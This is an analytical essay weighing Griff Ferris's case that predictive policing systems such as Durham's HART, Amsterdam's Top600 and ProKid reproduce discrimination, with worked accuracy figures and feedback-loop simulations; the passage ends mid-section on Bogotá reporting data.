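# Griff Ferris's case that predictive policing reproduces racial and socio-economic discrimination

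## Ferris's argument and the police data it starts from

Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to estimate where crime will occur or who will commit it, so that police can act beforehand. Place-based systems score locations for the risk of future crime, while person-based systems score or list individuals for the risk of future offending. Police forces that buy or build such software expect it to help them send scarce officers where they are most needed. Critics answer that the software learns from records of past policing, and so directs officers back to the people and districts they already watched most. Griff Ferris, a British researcher and campaigner, argues that these systems reproduce racial and socio-economic discrimination and treat people as criminals before any offence, and that governments should ban them.

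Ferris has worked on the subject at three organisations. He was Legal and Policy Officer at Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, where he took part in a challenge to police use of live facial recognition, according to a conference biography, CogX's *Griff Ferris*. While there, he discussed predictive policing and institutional bias in a podcast episode, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Predictive policing with Griff Ferris*. By 2021 he had moved to Fair Trials, an international organisation that campaigns for fair criminal proceedings, and he was its Senior Legal and Policy Officer by the 2023 podcast *Can AI discriminate?*. In 2025 he was a researcher at Statewatch, a London group that monitors civil liberties in Europe.

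Ferris's case has to be pieced together from texts that differ in authorship. Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021) is an organisational report that names no author but lists Ferris as one of three contacts. Ferris (2022) made the argument under his own name in *Automated Policing Helped Kill Chris Kaba*, an opinion article for Novara Media. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), written for Statewatch, presents the findings of partner organisations in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. The 2022 article repeats almost word for word the Fair Trials passage on what police records measure, so it is reasonable to attribute that reasoning to Ferris.

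Ferris and Lyall divide place-based systems into "hotspot" systems, which predict future crime locations from past ones, and environmental systems, which score a place by features such as street lighting, bus stops, fast-food outlets, benches and trees. Person-based systems may also estimate who will become a victim, or which crime reports are false. Ferris and Lyall say that most of these systems use classical statistical methods and no artificial intelligence, which makes them less advanced than the public debate implies. The two prefer the term automated decision-making system, meaning software whose output makes or informs a decision, whether or not it uses machine learning. Their argument still applies to the simpler systems, because a weighted checklist filled in from police files reproduces any flaws in those files, just as a neural network would.

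### The argument in six steps

1. Police records measure police activity, and only indirectly crime. Ferris calls the databases "a document of the crimes, locations and groups that are most policed".
2. That activity falls unequally. Police stop, search and arrest poor people, migrants and racialised people (Ferris's term for people whom society treats as belonging to a racial group and disadvantages on that ground) more than their offending would explain. This is what over-policing means.
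3. A system trained on the records therefore predicts future policing. Fair Trials argues that such tools are most accurate as forecasts of whom and where police will target next.
4. Police act on the prediction, with patrols, identity checks, searches, home raids and arrests.
5. Their actions create new records, which appear to confirm the prediction and shape the next one. This is the feedback loop, or in Ferris's phrase "a never-ending loop of discrimination".
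6. People bear the consequences without having committed an offence. When Fair Trials published its report, Ferris warned of people, sometimes children, whom police watch, search and arrest "even though no actual crime has been committed", as Fair Trials quoted him.

The first five steps are empirical, and each could be true of one police system and false of another. The sixth combines an empirical claim, that police search or arrest people on the basis of a score, with a moral claim, that this wrongs them. The moral claim would stand even if the data were unbiased and the predictions were good. The word "discrimination" in the fifth step also carries a moral judgement, since a loop could in principle magnify a random error as easily as a racial one. A critic who shows that some step in the loop fails has therefore answered the charge of discrimination but not the objection to punishing people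 in advance.

Ferris's fourth step concerns how a score affects an officer's judgement. In Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025), he said that the technologies give authorities "the suspicion, the reasonable cause and the justification" to intervene, a phrase he had already used in 2022. His example in 2022 was Chris Kaba, an unarmed 24-year-old whom a Metropolitan Police officer shot dead in south London after a number plate camera linked the car he was driving to an earlier firearms incident. Ferris argued that officers took the alert as proof that the driver was armed and dangerous. A jury acquitted the officer of murder in 2024. The case fits Ferris's argument poorly because a number plate alert reports a past event rather than predicting a future one. At most, it illustrates how officers may respond to an automated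 warning.

In the 2025 statement Ferris also traced profiling and prediction to colonialism. None of the six steps depends on that history.

### Why records of policing mislead a computer

The first and third steps are easiest to see with numbers. Take two invented districts whose residents each commit 1,000 drug offences a year. Officers patrol one lightly and find 5 per cent of the offences; they patrol the other heavily and find 10 per cent. The files then hold 50 offences for one district and 100 for the other, and software trained on the files will score the second as twice as dangerous. In symbols, the records from district $i$ are

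$$R_i = O_i \times d_i$$

where $O_i$ is the number of offences and $d_i$ the share of them that reaches the files. The software has access only to $R_i$. It cannot tell a district with much crime from a district with many police.

The first step of Ferris's argument is strong for drug and weapons offences but much weaker for burglary, though he tends to state it for police data as a whole. Discovered crime, such as drug possession or carrying a knife, enters the records because police were there to find it, so $d_i$ rises with patrols. Reported crime, such as burglary, enters because a victim or witness tells the police, so $d_i$ depends mostly on whether people report it. Fair Trials correctly notes that both under-reporting and over-reporting distort crime records, but that distortion does not come from where officers patrol.

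The argument is strongest for records that contain no offence. Many person-based systems draw on police "intelligence", which can be an officer's uncorroborated note about who was seen with whom. Fair Trials points out that a criminal court would probably treat such notes as hearsay. Some systems also use stop and search records, so the software learns from an officer's suspicion even when the suspicion was wrong. Fair Trials makes the same point about what a system predicts. ProKid, a Dutch tool for scoring children, estimates the chance that a child will appear on a police system in relation to a crime, not the chance that the child will commit one.

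Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not solve the problem, because other variables, such as postcode, can act as proxies for it. Fair Trials says that Roma or migrants live in segregated districts in many European countries. Where they do, a correlation between postcode and arrests is also a correlation between ethnicity and arrests. Income and benefit records can also be proxies for ethnicity, and using them exposes poor people of any ethnicity to more police attention. Developers can delete proxies, but these are often hard to identify, and a model without any of them may no longer predict anything useful.

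Ferris also points to a source of skew that cleaning the data would not remove. The databases and algorithms are designed to concentrate on street crime, property crime and gangs. When a police force chooses to forecast those offences, that choice largely determines whose neighbourhoods the forecast will identify.

### The evidence that policing falls unequally

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is hard to check in much of Europe. Most European countries either forbid collecting criminal justice data by ethnicity or do not routinely collect it, so researchers have to ask people about their encounters with police.

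The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has done this on the largest scale. In its 2018 figures, as Fair Trials reports them, police had stopped 66 per cent of respondents of sub-Saharan African origin in Austria within five years, and more than half of those of South Asian origin in Greece. In the Netherlands, 20 per cent of respondents of North African heritage said police had stopped, searched or questioned them because of their ethnicity. Fair Trials also gives figures for Roma who said police stopped them for being Roma, ranging from 46 per cent in Spain to 84 per cent in Portugal. The 84 per cent is probably a share of those stopped and not of all Roma respondents, because Ferris and Lyall, citing the agency's 2017 study, say police had stopped almost half of Roma respondents in Portugal.

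Showing that police stop a minority more often than the majority requires data on both groups. The agency's older survey, from 2010, is more useful for this because it included majority respondents. In six of the ten member states it covered, but not in the other four, police had stopped minority respondents more often than majority respondents in the previous year. Respondents' reports of being stopped are stronger evidence than their beliefs about the officer's motive, since a person who is stopped cannot see whom the officer let pass.

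Ferris and Lyall report that France's human rights ombudsman found young men perceived as Black or Arab were 20 times more likely to be stopped by police than the rest of the population. But the rest of the population includes women and pensioners, so part of the gap must be due to age and sex.

Police officers' own accounts are in some ways better evidence than any of these percentages. In 2012 researchers studied "proactive" policing in Amsterdam for the city's police. They found that officers routinely sorted the public into probable victims and probable perpetrators, and mainly targeted young Moroccan-Dutch and Eastern European men. The officers' term *doelgroepen* ("target groups") also covered people of Surinamese and Antillean descent and parts of the white working class. One officer said he searched more Moroccans in the west of the city and more Antilleans in the south-east. Another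 had stopped a Moroccan man because his bicycle looked too expensive for a Moroccan. In Belgium, where police have had no duty to record their stops, an officer told Amnesty International that he used ethnic profiling and did not know how else to do the job.

The Amsterdam officers defended their choices by saying that the groups they stopped were over-represented in the crime statistics. This is the same feedback loop, operating through human memory and printed tables. The study covers only one force, more than a decade ago, but it establishes that ethnicity was a factor in that force's decisions to stop people, which a survey cannot do. It also suggests that software would take over an existing habit there, but not how much worse the software would make it.

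Court and prison figures also suggest discrimination, though some are stronger evidence than others. Ferris and Lyall cite a Belgian study in which defendants with names perceived as Muslim were more likely to be convicted than those with names perceived as white Belgian. The finding is persuasive because other things were equal. They also cite the over-representation of foreign citizens among suspects and prisoners in Germany, but this is weaker evidence because it could reflect bias, differences in offending, or a population of foreign residents that is younger and more male. Fair Trials reports that 40 per cent of foreign prisoners in Council of Europe states were awaiting trial, compared with 25 per cent of all prisoners. Some of that gap may reflect judges' fear that defendants without local ties will abscond.

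The evidence on class is weaker. The Amsterdam label included some white working-class people, and Fair Trials shows that several systems use income, benefits or debt as inputs, but neither finding measures how often police stop poor people compared with rich people who behave the same way.

### The dispute over stop and search ratios

England and Wales publish stop and search figures by ethnicity, and British campaigners rely on them heavily. The usual measure divides the number of searches per 1,000 Black people by the number per 1,000 white people. In 2021 Fair Trials put this ratio at almost ten, a figure now at least five years old. The ratio mattered to Fair Trials' argument because West Midlands Police had trained a crime prediction tool on stop and search data. Stop and search remains common. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* counted 528,582 searches in the year to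 March 2025, down 1.4 per cent, and StopWatch UK (2026) reported in a campaign newsletter, *October 2026*, that searches had since gone up.

Critics object that a ratio to population cannot separate bias from two other explanations. One group may commit more of the offences that searches aim to find, or its members may spend more time where police patrol. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), an assessment of predictive policing published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Jillian Snider starts from the related point that crime is not randomly distributed. If officers go where victims report violence, residents of those streets will meet more officers, whatever the officers think of them.

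Small numbers of searches also make local disparity figures less reliable. In the last quarter of 2025/26, Dorset Police searched Black people at 13.04 times the rate per head of white people, up from 9.52 times a quarter earlier. The force's *Q4 stop and search performance report 2025/26* warns that this ratio ignores the make-up of particular districts and the fact that police stop people away from home. It records 481 searches in the quarter, of which 5.6 per cent, or about 27, were of Black people. If the number of searches of white people had stayed the same, about seven extra searches of Black people would explain the whole rise. Missing data also makes national disparities harder to measure. StopWatch's *Turning a spotlight on stop and search* reports that 18 per cent of searches under the main power in 2024/25 had no self-defined ethnicity on record.

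The campaigners reply that 76 per cent of stops in 2019/20 led to no further action. This is good evidence for Ferris's first step, because it means that the suspicion behind a recorded search usually came to nothing, so a system that counts searches as a sign of criminality is counting officers' mistakes. It is not evidence of racial bias, because officers could be wrong equally often about people of every race.

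To detect bias, one has to compare the success rates of searches between groups. If officers search Black people on weaker grounds, those searches should find something less often. StopWatch reports figures for London under section 60, a power that lets officers search without suspicion in a designated area for a limited time. In 2024/25, officers found nothing in 80 of 107 searches of white people (75 per cent) and in 396 of 504 searches of Black people (79 per cent). Campaigners would expect a gap in this direction, but with only 107 searches of white people, it could easily be due to chance. Fair Trials, however, cites a 2018 study by JUSTICIA, a network it coordinates, which found that in states with ethnicity data, Black people were more likely than white people to be arrested as a result of a search. Defenders of the police could take this as a sign that searches of Black people were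 better founded, but critics could answer that an arrest is also an officer's decision and may carry the same bias as the search.

Even reliable success rates would not show whether officers hold different groups to the same standard. Suppose officers search anyone they judge at least 10 per cent likely to be carrying something illegal. In one group, half of the people searched are 20 per cent likely to be carrying something and half are 80 per cent likely, so 50 per cent of searches succeed. In another group, half are 20 per cent likely and half are 40 per cent likely, so 30 per cent of searches succeed. The success rates differ even though officers applied the same threshold to both groups.

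The published ratios show a large difference in police contact, but not how much of it is over-policing in the strict sense. Measuring that would require data on offending that does not come from the police, such as confidential surveys of self-reported offending. Ferris's argument about software does not depend on such a measure, because the choice of record changes what a system learns, whatever the reason for the difference in contact. StopWatch calculates that police in London arrested Black people under section 60 at 13 times the white rate per head. The same figures imply that police searched them at about 18 times the white rate, and searched them and found nothing at about 19 times. StopWatch cautions that the numbers are small. But a system that counted those searches would rate Black Londoners as a greater risk, relative to white Londoners, than one that counted the arrests.

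## What the documented police systems show

Most of the cases behind Ferris's argument come from two reports. *Automating Injustice*, by Fair Trials, draws on police and municipal documents, earlier studies, journalism and defence lawyers' accounts. Fair Trials chose some systems because they were typical and others because they showed the "most harmful impact". For the 2025 Statewatch report, partner organisations sent freedom of information requests, searched contracts and internal evaluations, reviewed technical studies, and interviewed developers, police officials and people affected by the systems. Ferris and Lyall report that authorities refused or ignored many of the requests, often citing commercial secrecy or national security. The cases are good evidence about particular systems, but they are not a representative sample.

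### Amsterdam's lists and the scoring of children

In 2012 the city of Amsterdam, with the police and social services, started the Top600, a list of people over 16 whom it considers most likely to commit "high-impact" crimes such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. The criteria, which cover the previous five years, are an arrest for such a crime, an appearance before a judge, and at least three contacts with the prosecution service together with a sentence. The threshold is lower for people under 21. Fair Trials quotes these criteria but doesn't establish whether people must meet all of them. If they must, everyone on the Top600 has a conviction, and the list is closer to a register of repeat offenders than to a forecast about innocent people.

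Ferris's objection applies better to how people stay on the list. They can leave only after a year without an arrest for certain violent crimes, and an arrest counts even if nothing comes of it. Police arrested one 24-year-old three times in 2011 and 2012 for street robbery and released him each time before a judge had assessed the arrest, yet the arrests kept him listed. Eline Groenendaal, a lawyer who has worked with listed men, said that police picked up one of them, Jesse, whenever they were looking for a street robbery suspect, and usually found within a day that he had not done it. So being listed leads to arrests, and a rule that counts arrests is enough to prolong the listing, without any machine learning.

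Prosecutors said they would seek higher penalties for listed people who committed robberies, and would also pursue their minor offences. Officers used small infringements to put pressure on those who did not cooperate, an approach officials called "Very Irritating Policing". Diana Sardjoe, whose son was on the list, said detectives came to her home "all the time". When police traced stolen property to her apartment block, they took away her son and his 15-year-old brother, then released both. Sardjoe later founded an organisation for mothers in the same position. Families and defence lawyers are not neutral witnesses, but police officers described much the same practice, and one said the force had a picture of listed people "almost hour by hour".

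The Dutch public broadcaster NPO reported in 2020 that more than a third of the boys and young men on the Top600 were of Moroccan descent. Fair Trials sees this and the concentration of listed people in a few districts as signs of ethnic and socio-economic discrimination. The figure shows who bears the extra policing. But a list built from arrests will roughly match the ethnic make-up of the people arrested, so the figure cannot show whether the disparity comes from biased arrests or differences in offending, or whether the list added bias of its own.

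The Top400, which the city added in 2015 for children under 16, relies on weaker evidence. To create it, officials asked districts and neighbouring municipalities for their ten most "troublesome" young people, removed those already on the Top600, and used the characteristics the rest had in common as entry criteria. The criteria were therefore based on officials' opinions of children, including any prejudice in those opinions.

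One route onto the Top400 requires that police have suspected the child of a high-impact crime and that the child meets three further criteria. These include frequent absence from school, at least three changes of primary school, and involvement in a domestic violence incident, even as a victim or witness. The other requires one arrest and a worrying pattern of police contacts, either the child's own or those of people close to the child. Fair Trials writes that the Top400 targets victims and witnesses. Under the published criteria, being a victim counts towards a child's listing but is not enough alone. Children stay on the list for at least two years.

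Some children were added to the Top400 through ProKid, the police tool that predicts future police records rather than offences. In July 2016, the city added 125 people on the basis of ProKid assessments. ProKid gives a child, or the child's address, one of four colours, from white for no sign of risk to red for critical danger. Its inputs include every recorded contact with police, whether as suspect, victim or witness, and the records of parents and others in the household. A child can therefore be rated a higher risk because his father beats his mother. Police register and monitor the children ProKid flags and refer their families to youth care and child protection services.

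The score that leads to a referral for such a child can also lead to the Top400, which combines care with policing. One mother said that officials threatened to remove children from families who refused the care. A defender could say that the child does need help and that a referral is not a punishment, but this argument does not cover the Top400's policing.

ProKid also made many mistakes. Fair Trials reports that an evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry examined 2,444 children whom the tool had marked yellow, orange or red, and judged 1,542 of the assessments, or 63 per cent, correct. The other 902 are a serious failure. About a third of the assessments involved system errors, registration errors or irrelevant incidents. An assessment counted as correct if the records justified the colour, so the 63 per cent does not show how many of the children went on to offend.

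### Nationality as an input

Police in the Dutch town of Roermond included foreign nationality in their definition of the crime they were looking for. Their Sensing Project, a pilot that began in 2019, aimed to catch pickpockets and shoplifters on their way to a shopping centre. Number plate cameras fed a points system in which a car could gain points for having a Romanian plate, being a German rental car of a certain age, carrying several people, or approaching from Germany. A high total produced a "hit", and officers could stop the car and check everyone in it.

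The police's own study had found that about 60 per cent of suspects for these thefts were Dutch and about 22 per cent came from Eastern Europe. The project nevertheless targeted "mobile banditry", which by the police's definition only foreigners commit. Even if Eastern Europeans were a small enough share of visitors to make 22 per cent a high figure, that would not explain why the police excluded the majority of suspects from the outset.

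The project also had a feedback loop that did not depend on past over-policing. When officers stopped a car and found nothing suspicious, they still entered its details in the police system, and this raised the car's score on its next visit. Amnesty International, which investigated the project, said police could not show that it worked and had designed it in a way that made its effect on theft hard to measure.

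P3-DSS, which Spain's national police use to plan patrols, is harder to judge. It divides Madrid's residents into nationality groups and sets a "police contact goal" for each. Ferris and Lyall object that the groups are in effect placeholders for race, but they also write that the goal allocates patrol time to each group according to its size. Such a rule could be meant to prevent over-policing by keeping patrols from concentrating on districts where one nationality lives. Whether it does so depends on how the system weighs the goal against predicted crime. Using nationality data does not by itself show which way a system discriminates, because a developer who wants to equalise police contact between groups also needs to know who belongs to them.

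### Income and postcode as proxies

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System, a place-based system introduced nationwide in 2017, shows why deleting a variable may change little. One of its original inputs was the number of "non-Western" residents with at least one foreign-born parent. The category was odd and offensive, since it counted people of Japanese and Indonesian origin as Western but people of Turkish origin as non-Western. The police removed it that year but kept data on income, benefits, house prices, family size and distance to the nearest known offender.

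If the remaining variables are proxies for ethnicity, they take over part of the deleted variable's weight when developers refit the model, and the forecasts may hardly change. Fair Trials considers this likely but does not compare the maps from before and after 2017. Its argument about class does not depend on that comparison, because the system counts people on benefits and has no equivalent measure of the very rich. Poverty can therefore raise an area's score directly.

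In England, Durham Constabulary used a commercial proxy to assess individuals. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether a person under arrest would commit a serious offence (high risk), a lesser one (moderate) or none (low) over the next two years. Only people in the moderate group could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let those who completed it avoid prosecution. Of HART's 34 variables, 29 concerned the person's criminal history. The others were age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports and two kinds of postcode data.

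One of the postcode variables came from Mosaic, a marketing product from the credit reference company Experian. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group where Ferris once worked, exposed this in *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham* (2018). Mosaic sorts households into types, which then had names such as "Asian Heritage", "Crowded Kaleidoscope" and "Low Income Workers". According to the group's *Written evidence (NTL0037)* to Parliament, Durham paid £25,913 for the data, and the police later dropped the variable.

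HART's developers wrote that postcodes were unlikely to act as a proxy for race in Durham because of the make-up of its population, though they had not tested this. Fair Trials calls their reasoning deeply misguided, but it is plausible because Durham's population is largely white and the force used only the 28 most common Mosaic types in the county, which may not have included "Asian Heritage". HART is better evidence of discrimination by class than by race, since its developers acknowledged that postcodes could reflect deprivation.

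HART's developers also warned that the postcode data could create a feedback loop if police concentrated on the areas with the highest forecasts. Because it came from people who built the system, the warning gives Ferris's argument support from outside campaign groups. But they described the loop as a risk and did not report observing it. HART assessed people whom police had already arrested, so the loop would begin only if the force also used the forecasts to direct patrols.

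### How accurate was HART?

HART predicted one of three outcomes, which were not equally common, and its overall accuracy was 62 per cent. Fair Trials describes this as "little better than a guess", which would be right if there had been only two outcomes and they were equally common. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested the model on 14,882 detentions from 2013 that had not been used to build it. The table shows the results as percentages of all detentions.

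| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 18.49 |
| Moderate risk | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 | 50.95 |
| Low risk | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 | 30.55 |
| Total | 11.86 | 48.35 | 39.79 | 100 |

The correct forecasts lie on the diagonal and add up to 62.8 per cent. A person who assigned the three labels at random, as often as HART did, would be right in

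$$0.185 \times 0.119 + 0.510 \times 0.484 + 0.306 \times 0.398 \approx 0.39$$

or 39 per cent of cases. Calling everyone moderate would have scored 48 per cent. HART was clearly better than either, though nobody should mistake it for an accurate tool.

HART's high-risk forecasts could do the most harm, and Fair Trials overstates their accuracy when it says they were 52 per cent accurate. In Urwin's results, that figure is the share of people with a serious outcome whom HART had marked as high risk. Only 33.8 per cent of the high-risk forecasts came true (their precision). That is almost three times the base rate of 11.9 per cent, so the label was informative. But of about 2,750 high-risk forecasts, some 1,820 were wrong, including 332 in which the person had no new offence on record.

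The developers had accepted this trade-off deliberately. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who built the model with the force, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that the strength of machine learning lies in choosing which errors to avoid. Durham most wanted to avoid calling someone low risk who then committed a serious offence, which happened in 2.4 per cent of low-risk forecasts. Avoiding this error meant that the tool wrongly marked a large group of people as dangerous, and they would have lost access to Checkpoint if officers had followed it.

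Urwin's case studies also support Ferris's claim that such systems predict police action. She described three people whom HART had forecast as low risk but who, by its definition, later committed serious offences. Police arrested two of them for sexual offences but took no further action, and a court acquitted the third of arson and grievous bodily harm. HART was evidently forecasting arrest, though some of the three may have been guilty, since many offences never lead to a conviction.

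HART did worse in live use. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported preliminary results for people detained between September 2016 and October 2017. The tool was right 53.8 per cent of the time and custody officers 52.2 per cent. Fair Trials again compared the result to flipping a coin in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. The comparison is still wrong for three outcomes, but if the outcomes were divided as in 2013, calling everyone moderate would have scored only about five points less. The gain of 1.6 points over custody officers is more discouraging for a police force deciding whether to buy such a tool.

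Fair Trials also obtained figures showing that the tool was used on 12,200 people and produced 3,292 high-risk assessments. If the precision from 2013 had held, about 2,200 of those assessments would have been wrong. We don't know how many people the police prosecuted because of a high-risk assessment. Durham has not released the charging figures, and *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that custody officers kept their discretion.

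### The violence model that never went into use

West Midlands Police led the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project involving several forces. One of its models was meant to identify people who would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within 24 months. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes the method. The model would score everyone already known to the participating forces, using their past offences, how often they had been victims, mentions in intelligence reports, and links to people charged with such violence. The developers left out ethnicity, gender and location. They counted a prediction as correct if police charged the person, so the model was again predicting a police decision.

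The team reported a precision of 54 per cent for the West Midlands and 74 per cent for West Yorkshire. Fair Trials mentions only the lower figure, as "just 54 per cent", and treats it as a weakness. But precision means little without a base rate, and a first gun or knife offence is rare. Suppose that one person in 100 on the police files would be charged with one within two years. Picking names at random would give a precision of 1 per cent, so a model that reached 54 per cent would be 54 times as precise. That would be a very good forecast, but the model would still be wrong about almost half of the people it flagged, which matters if the result is a police visit.

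By spring 2020 the team had found coding errors that made the model unviable, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) papers. Months before, the team had described the model as nearly ready for use and reported no significant problems with its data. One committee member called the discovery a "stark reminder" of what an inaccurate model could do to people. The team replied that it would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based on machine learning alone.

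Fair Trials published its report more than a year after these papers, and so criticised a precision score that the developers had already abandoned. The coding error would have supported its argument much better, because a model came close to scoring large numbers of people with faulty code, and outsiders could not have seen the fault from the published precision. But the team found the fault before anyone used the model, which is what defenders of testing and oversight say should happen. Futurism reported that police stopped developing the model without ever using it.

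### Which systems still run

Several of the best-known systems are no longer in use. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 according to Thompson, or in 2021 according to Fair Trials, because keeping it up to date and within legal and ethical rules took too many resources. Kent Police dropped the place-based system PredPol in 2018 after five years, as Big Brother Watch told Parliament. The French gendarmerie has stopped using its two hotspot systems, PredVol and PAVED. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* reported that at least two risk-scoring models in Avon and Somerset were abandoned after Bristol council staff lost confidence in them.

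Other systems have stayed in use. Ferris and Lyall found P3-DSS in national use in Spain in 2025, and EuroCop, a commercial system, in seven Spanish regions. Three German states had hotspot systems, down from six in 2018. West Midlands Police disclosed in December 2025 that it was using four machine learning models. Fair Trials described the Dutch systems as active in 2021, but that account does not show whether they still are.

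Withdrawals are some evidence against the idea that these systems inevitably spread, but police have not necessarily given up on prediction. Forces tend to drop a particular product because it is expensive, unreliable or hard to defend, and may then adopt another.

### The missing comparison

Ferris's cases show that some police forces have built nationality, poverty and unproven suspicion into their scores, and that people on police lists have faced repeated arrests, home visits and job losses. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this happens, but not to prove Ferris's broader claim, made in response to the HART figures, that the data behind these systems "always results in historic discrimination being hardwired" into decisions. Campaigners chose many of the cases because they involved harm, and they inferred discrimination in the Crime Anticipation System from its inputs without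 measuring who was stopped.

Ferris also says that the systems exacerbate racism, a stronger claim than that they reproduce it. Testing this claim requires knowing what police would have done without the software. The 2012 study of proactive policing in Amsterdam found that ethnicity influenced whom officers stopped, so some people on the Top600 might have drawn police attention even without the list. A researcher could compare listed people with others who narrowly missed the criteria, or compare stops by ethnicity before and after the list began. Neither report contains such a comparison.

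HART comes closest to providing a comparison between a tool's forecasts and officers' own. For seven weeks in 2016, custody officers recorded their forecasts without seeing the tool's. In the 888 cases that Urwin analysed, HART rated 15.1 per cent of people as high risk and the officers rated 6.4 per cent. Both gave that rating to about 14 of the same people. Had officers deferred to the software, they would have excluded more people from Checkpoint as too dangerous than they would have on their own judgement. Urwin did not break the disagreements down by ethnicity or income, so it remains unknown whether the software would have made the decisions more unequal or only harsher.

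## What simulations and field trials show

The documented cases include no measure of what police would have done without the software. Simulations can provide one, because researchers who generate the simulated crimes know how much a prediction differs from them. HART's developers warned of a feedback loop, and the Roermond police built one into their car scores, but neither case shows when a loop worsens an initial bias.

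Suppose, as an illustration, that districts A and B have equal crime, but police have 60 crime records for A and 40 for B. Each round the software sends every patrol to the district with more records, and officers discover 10 crimes there. Nobody patrols B, so police record none of its crimes. After ten rounds A has 160 of the 200 records. The table shows how the result changes if victims in each district also report 10 crimes a round, or if police divide their patrols differently.

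| Where patrols go | Crimes that enter the records | A's records after ten rounds | A's share | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | Discovered only | 160 of 200 | 80% | 100% |
| All to the district with more records | Reported only | 160 of 300 | 53% | 50% |
| All to the district with more records | Both | 260 of 400 | 65% | 67% |
| Split in proportion to records | Discovered only | 120 of 200 on average | 60% | 60% on average |

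Victims' reports bring the shares closer to equal because they come from both districts, wherever the police are. A proportional split of patrols preserves the bias, since district A gets 60 per cent of the patrols and those patrols find 60 per cent of the new crimes. Such a system would reproduce past discrimination without making it worse. Ferris's "never-ending loop" is therefore possible, but whether the bias grows depends on how a force allocates patrols and which records it uses.

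### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known test with real data is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran the algorithm that PredPol's makers had published on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had 200 times more recorded drug arrests than elsewhere in the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). According to The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology, the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys find similar drug use among people of all races.

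*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reused the Oakland data, in which drug records were a misleading measure of drug use. The area with the most records had 87 times as many as a randomly chosen area (609 against 7), but its estimated number of daily drug use incidents was only 1.6 times as high (3.69 against 2.36).

One objection is that people may buy or carry drugs far from home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing, which makes home addresses a reasonable guide. This doesn't account for the many incidents of dealing, but they could hardly explain an 87-fold gap.

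A more serious objection is that PredPol did not work this way. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the company has said it uses no data on drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. The Oakland simulation shows what happens when a force trains a sound algorithm on the records least suited to it, so it supports Ferris's case against systems that learn from stop and search or police intelligence more strongly than his case against burglary forecasts. The loop in the simulation also depended on assuming that officers would find additional crime wherever the software sent them.

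### How a loop runs away

In Ensign and colleagues' simplest mathematical model, one officer visits one of two districts each day, choosing at random with odds set by the number of records for each. If the officer finds a crime, the district gains a record. The model is a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols that district A ends up with is a random draw from a beta distribution:

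$$x_A \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of records at the start. With 60 and 40 records, A's final share averages 60 per cent and typically lands within about 5 points of that. With 6 and 4 the average is the same, but the typical deviation is 15 points. However long the process runs, the software never learns that the districts are identical.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues proved that if an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, all patrols eventually go to B, though this can take a very long time. On average, B's records grow in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1, so A's records would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting number before B's share rose from half to nine tenths. This happens faster if crime rates differ more or if the software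 discards old records. With the Oakland figures, and 1 per cent of records disappearing each round, the simulated patrols converged on the busiest area within 1,000 days.

Victims' reports weaken the loop considerably. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both match the true crime rates, A's share of patrols settles at

$$x_A = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda_A \kappa}$$

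where $\lambda_A$ is A's true share of crime and $\kappa$ is the sum of the two crime rates divided by the difference between them (B's minus A's). For rates of 10 and 11 per cent, $\kappa$ is 21 and B gets 53.6 per cent of patrols, when its share of crime is 52.4 per cent. For the busiest and the randomly chosen areas of Oakland, the busiest gets 66 per cent instead of 61. These are small errors compared with sending every patrol to one place. PredPol's own algorithm did less well, and in the simulations of Ensign and colleagues it stayed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

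Their remedy is for the software to discard discovered crimes in proportion to the time police spend in a district. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in one district, the software discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there. With this filter, both the urn model and PredPol settled around the correct rates. A developer can apply it only if police records distinguish discovered crimes from reported ones, and it does not correct for officers who treat people differently within a district.

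### When victims do not report equally

A force that trains its software only on victims' reports avoids this loop, but the reports may be skewed. Akpinar and colleagues examined this with a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, removed the crimes victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose the 50 square kilometres with the most predicted crime as hot spots.

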